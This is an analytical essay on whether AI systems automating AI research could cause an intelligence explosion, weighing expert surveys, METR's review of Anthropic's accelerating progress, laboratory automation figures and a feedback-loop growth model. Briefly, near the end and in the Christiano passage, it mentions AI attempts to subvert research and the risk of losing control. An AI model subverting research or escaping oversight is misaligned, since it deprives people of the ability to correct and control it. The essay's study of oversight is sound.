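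The interim report gives no probabilities and no count of who agreed. It mentions a rationale for the scientists' comfort but doesn't explain it. In his comment, Arel attributed the panel's caution to disappointment that AI had not yet had its breakthrough, and warned that one might come fairly soon. He named deep learning as a promising field, and it transformed AI within a few years. Vinge, in a friendlier comment, agreed with the panel that better tools for collaboration were important, and thought they would do more than anything else to ensure a good outcome.

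Thorstad opens his 2024 paper with this panel and says the AAAI convened it "recently", but the panel met fifteen years earlier. That was before deep learning's main successes, so its view of how fast AI was progressing is badly out of date. Its doubts about self-improvement could still be right, but the report contains no argument we could assess.

Most surveys of expert opinion concern the arrival of human-level AI, so they are evidence about Chalmers's first premise but not about what would happen afterwards. Thorstad cites one by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which the median respondent among highly cited AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2070.

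The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 29 per cent called it likely or quite likely, 21 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 50 per cent considered it unlikely or quite unlikely. In 2023 the figures were 29, 24 and 47 per cent.

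The answers hardly changed over seven years, even though AI advanced enormously. This may be because the question assumes that AI already does the research, so reaching that point sooner needn't change the answer. The wording is also ambiguous. Someone who agrees that a feedback loop "could" speed up progress tenfold may still doubt that it would.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change experts' forecasts. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions are nearly equivalent, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

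In a small pilot study in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants a narrower question, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was about 20 per cent among AI experts and about 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting short-term political and economic events. A threefold acceleration is far less than a strong intelligence explosion, but even an 8 per cent chance of it would justify the reporting rule in the earlier example.

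### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Horvitz, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel, is also an author. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part, as HotNews.ro noted in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

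They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This is close to the weak hypothesis, since it doesn't require infinite growth or a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a mouse's. GovAI's summary of the paper says that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on leading models. The summary calls the evidence that this would overcome diminishing returns "preliminary". According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the authors accept that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

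So the paper shows that many prominent researchers consider an intelligence explosion possible and worth preparing for. It doesn't show that they consider one likely. It also doesn't show that most AI researchers agree with them, because the 22 authors aren't a random sample of the field. Nor are they 22 independent sources of evidence, because they include Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whose estimates of the returns to software research, discussed earlier, are a large part of the quantitative case.

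### What such opinion is worth

Advocates have a poor record of predicting dates. Good guessed 1978, and in 1996 Yudkowsky suggested 2021. Ben Goertzel thought in 2007 that a coordinated effort could bring about the singularity by around 2016. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites this update, whose forecast is precise enough to be tested soon.

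Sceptics have made mistakes too. Modis cited the end of the "Internet rush" as evidence of a general slowdown, because the number of users had stopped growing for the time being. That number has since more than doubled. Bringsjord and his co-authors took machines' failure at simple programming as a sign that human-level AI was improbable. Machines learned to program shortly afterwards. Given these errors, neither camp deserves much trust about timing. The errors are little evidence of who is right about the feedback loop, because AI has not yet taken over AI research.

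Someone who has changed their mind may be more informative than someone who has always held the same view. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano long expected AI to take off relatively gradually. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. New evidence presumably persuaded him, though he is warning about control and doesn't give a rate of growth. Horvitz's signature on the 2026 paper is similar but weaker evidence, since someone can think an intelligence explosion unlikely and still want governments to prepare.

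Company leaders have an interest in making AI sound momentous, because investors pay for what they expect it to become. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that several of them thought the singularity had arrived. Axios described the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Engineers were already using computers to design better chips by 1998, so under that definition the singularity had arrived by then.

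The 2026 paper has 22 authors, four of whom list an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Those companies might profit from the excitement, but the paper also recommends that governments find ways to limit the pace of AI progress, which could cost the companies a great deal. Strict rules could hurt smaller rivals more, though. The AAAI panel had interests as well, since alarm about AI might have led to restrictions on its members' research. We can't settle the question by discounting everyone with something to gain, because few people who know the subject well would be left.

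It helps to separate what Pachocki and Clark have observed from what they predict. They can see how much research their companies' AI systems do, which outsiders can't, but they have no comparable advantage in judging whether returns will hold up over the next ten doublings. Chan and colleagues propose requiring companies to report how much of their research is automated, how fast they are progressing and how they divide their research spending. Outsiders could use those figures to check the insiders' claims and estimate the returns themselves.

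## What AI research done by AI systems shows so far

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let researchers from METR, the organisation that publishes the time horizon, examine internal data on training and computing, see results for unreleased models, and interview staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's report, published on 5 November, mainly found that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

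On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A company can also speed up by buying computers faster than before, but METR was confident that this wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it called that number very uncertain. If the number is right, AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

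This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop exists, because it measures how fast the models improved and not just how much work the AI did. But the loop could still be too weak to sustain itself. One doubling in the speed of progress could be the start of an intelligence explosion, or a one-time increase after which progress continues at the new pace.

The evidence is also hard to check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of what METR considered the most useful evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That may well be true, but Anthropic was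 also preparing to sell shares to the public and had commercial reasons to keep its methods secret.

In the system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with the model, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

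### Who writes the code and who leads the work

Most other figures from the laboratories describe how much work AI does, which is easier to count than how much faster research goes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code, its programming agent, came out in February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines in its production code that it can trace to Claude. The remaining lines include some that other software generated, so the true share may be higher.

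The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure measures quantity and not quality. Faster coding speeds up only one part of research, and Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

In September Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI and described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. At level AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3, it does large portions under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution without human involvement. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development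 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own Claude models to rate how much credit Claude should get. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor its key metrics, which would help address this conflict of interest.

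The index is compatible with METR's result. If the work Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.7 times, people would have to do the remaining three-quarters about a quarter faster, which is plausible because AI collaborates on nearly all of it. The comparison is rough, because the work Claude leads takes some time and a quarter of the tasks may not account for a quarter of the hours.

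OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also admits in its post on the subject that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

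In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, which means running models to write code, had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. OpenAI is unlikely to have made this change unless it found the coding agents useful, but the figure measures their share of compute, not what they achieved with it.

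Both companies sell these models, so they have a reason to choose measures that make the models look useful. Anthropic does publish many of the caveats about its figures.

### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

In a test that comes closer to research, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

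Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR that suggests how much the starting code matters. METR had an agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model whose contributors compete to train it faster. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run, so the experiment needs repeating.

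Agents have also done well on an open research question when they had a score to improve. Anthropic had a group of them study whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from zero, the weak model's own performance, to 100 per cent, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work, using computing that cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

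Agents have done worse without such a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach, but the failure is consistent with agents' better results on scored tasks. There, an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep those that raise the score, but no score measures whether a finding is worth publishing.

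Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It judged the best model's suggestion to be better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

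Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these percentages don't mean that the models have better judgement than researchers. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step had been good, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, since the models were tested on the same moments.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, models can improve quickly on standard tests without getting much better at researchers' actual work. Research could still speed up despite flat scores, because people may use AI for the parts it does well and do the rest themselves.

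### Three factors that must multiply to more than 1

Cunningham and colleagues (two of whom, including Cunningham, work at METR) offer a way to judge whether the loop is strong enough. In their September 2026 model, AI progress accelerates without more staff or computing if

(λ/β) × u × c > 1

Here λ/β measures the returns to research, as in Jones's model. The second factor, u, is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable. The third, c, is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient.

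In the earlier version with AI researchers, growth accelerated when λ exceeded β. Here, better algorithms add to research effort only by making AI more capable, so λ × u × c must exceed β instead. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition above.

The paper estimates that the first factor is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. To measure effort, Cunningham and colleagues average the growth of staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research, giving more weight to inputs on which companies spend more. A company that spends its money well gets the same benefit from the last dollar spent on each input, so its spending shows how much each input matters. No laboratory publishes the share of its spending that goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues assume this share is still small,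 but if it isn't, effort has been growing faster than threefold a year and the first factor is below 1.

For the third factor, they define capability as the exponential of the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so c is the number of points gained when efficiency rises about 2.7-fold. By comparing models trained with different amounts of computing, they estimate c at 6.5, which means doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume that better algorithms help exactly as much as an equivalent increase in computing, which is wrong if some algorithms help mainly at large scale.

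The second factor, u, is almost unknown, so the paper works out how large it would have to be. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, u must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive. At this threshold, a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which doubles research effort, so the next doubling takes as long as the last.

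Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has raised researchers' output. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. Studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering by then, but in March 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported that AI multiplied their output by about 4. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent per point. Doubling efficiency would then raise effort by a little under half, and the three factors multiply to about 0.56. On these numbers, progress would slow down if staff and computing stopped growing.

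### Why the 9 per cent is uncertain

The fourfold figure is the median answer of 130 employees, who compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised a company survey of model use for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

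Even a true fourfold gain in people's output wouldn't mean four times as much research effort, because research also needs computing power. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8. By October 2026, some Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR called this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

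These problems all suggest that the true value is below 9 per cent, but the calculation could also understate how strong the loop is now. It averages over 16 points, and the early ones may have added almost nothing. If the last eight points produced the whole fourfold gain, each was worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is probably rising. They observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they cite the rising self-reports and OpenAI's growing use of coding agents.

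The threshold could also be wrong, because other estimates of efficiency growth put the returns to research from 0.37 to 2.1. At 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, so the reported fourfold gain would already exceed it. The threshold would be above 40 per cent if the returns were 0.37.

METR's November result allows a rough check that doesn't depend on staff surveys. Suppose AI doubled the speed of progress while Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If research effort also doubled, each point raised effort by about 4 per cent. But suppose half of all progress comes from growth in computing, which didn't accelerate. Algorithmic progress must then have tripled in speed for overall progress to double. If researchers also duplicate one another's work so much that tripling progress takes nine times the effort (λ = 0.5), each point raised effort by about 15 per cent. Both figures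 would be higher if research was also getting harder. The doubling is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold and with one at or above it.

The calibration also leaves out other feedback loops. Better models earn money that pays for more chips, and more efficient inference lets the same chips run more AI researchers. With these loops included, progress could accelerate even if the three factors multiply to less than 1. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, spending more on the agent soon stopped helping, which suggests that the inference loop is weak for now.

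METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has no confidence in that conclusion because its view changed several times during the review. Most likely, the feedback loop was below the self-sustaining level for most of 2025 and has grown stronger since. Nobody has shown that it has reached that level, but the data aren't good enough to rule it out.

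### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI that gets rapidly better at AI research might not get rapidly better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which help produce goods and services in the wider economy. Only gains in narrow capabilities speed up further algorithmic progress. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness to a hospital or a builder rose at an ordinary pace.

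Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms, and whether that gain shrinks. For example, every doubling of efficiency might add 4 points to an AI system's skill at optimising code. Its skill at managing a difficult employee might rise by 4 points with the first doubling, 2 with the second and 1 with the third, and the gains might keep halving because the system has little data to learn from. Its skill as a manager would then never rise by more than 8 points in total, even if the doublings kept speeding up.

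AI could easily improve faster at narrow tasks than at broad ones, because a computer can check within minutes whether new code runs faster, while a manager may wait a year to find out whether a decision was right. Results in programming, games and much of mathematics can also be checked quickly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect narrow capabilities to accelerate before broad ones. METR's result may be an example, since METR warns that Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate the real improvement.

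Progress can also be uneven within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only the second. If AI cuts the computing that process needs to a tenth, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if the second process needed no computing, the total would still be 50, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a limited rise in efficiency a "growth spurt".

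Progress in checkable tasks could still spread to tasks that are harder to check. An AI system that searched for better algorithms might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce. Anthropic argues that AI systems may become good at "research taste", as they became good at explaining jokes after being bad at it. The examples give that view some support, but we can't tell from them how long the change would take for a skill that is much harder to score.

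### The data that would settle it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Several would provide measurements that the model of Cunningham and colleagues lacks.

| What we need to know | Data that Cunningham and colleagues want | Related metrics from Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
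| How fast algorithms improve | Computing used to train models since 2024 | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed test result |
| How fast research effort grows | Spending on staff, experiments and AI inference over time | Number of researchers, uses of computing, computing's share of research spending |
| How much a more capable model adds to research | Randomised trials of the benefit from extra capability | Comparisons of human, AI and mixed teams, staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time |

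The last row matters most because it concerns the factor we know least about. A trial could give similar teams different models and compare how much research they complete. If the models were one point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a 9 per cent gain from a 15 per cent gain, which would be nearly impossible. At the same rates per point, a ten-point gap would multiply the research completed by about 2.4 or about 4, and those results are much easier to tell apart. Companies would have to repeat the trial with newer models, because the value of a point is probably changing.

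Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. Companies could find out by giving teams random amounts of each, but this would be expensive. The cheapest option in their paper is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both, though the answers would only be opinions. Chan and colleagues think companies could collect figures on staff numbers and computing fairly easily. Trials with skilled people are expensive, and the results are hard to compare from year to year because the people differ.

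Some of their other metrics are about oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research. These metrics include lists of what AI systems may do without human approval and counts of attempts by AI to subvert research. They would show whether people could still catch mistakes if the loop sped up, but they wouldn't help estimate its strength.

A few companies hold most of this information. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. This would meet McCandlish's objection to giving competitors a roadmap, while letting officials see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.
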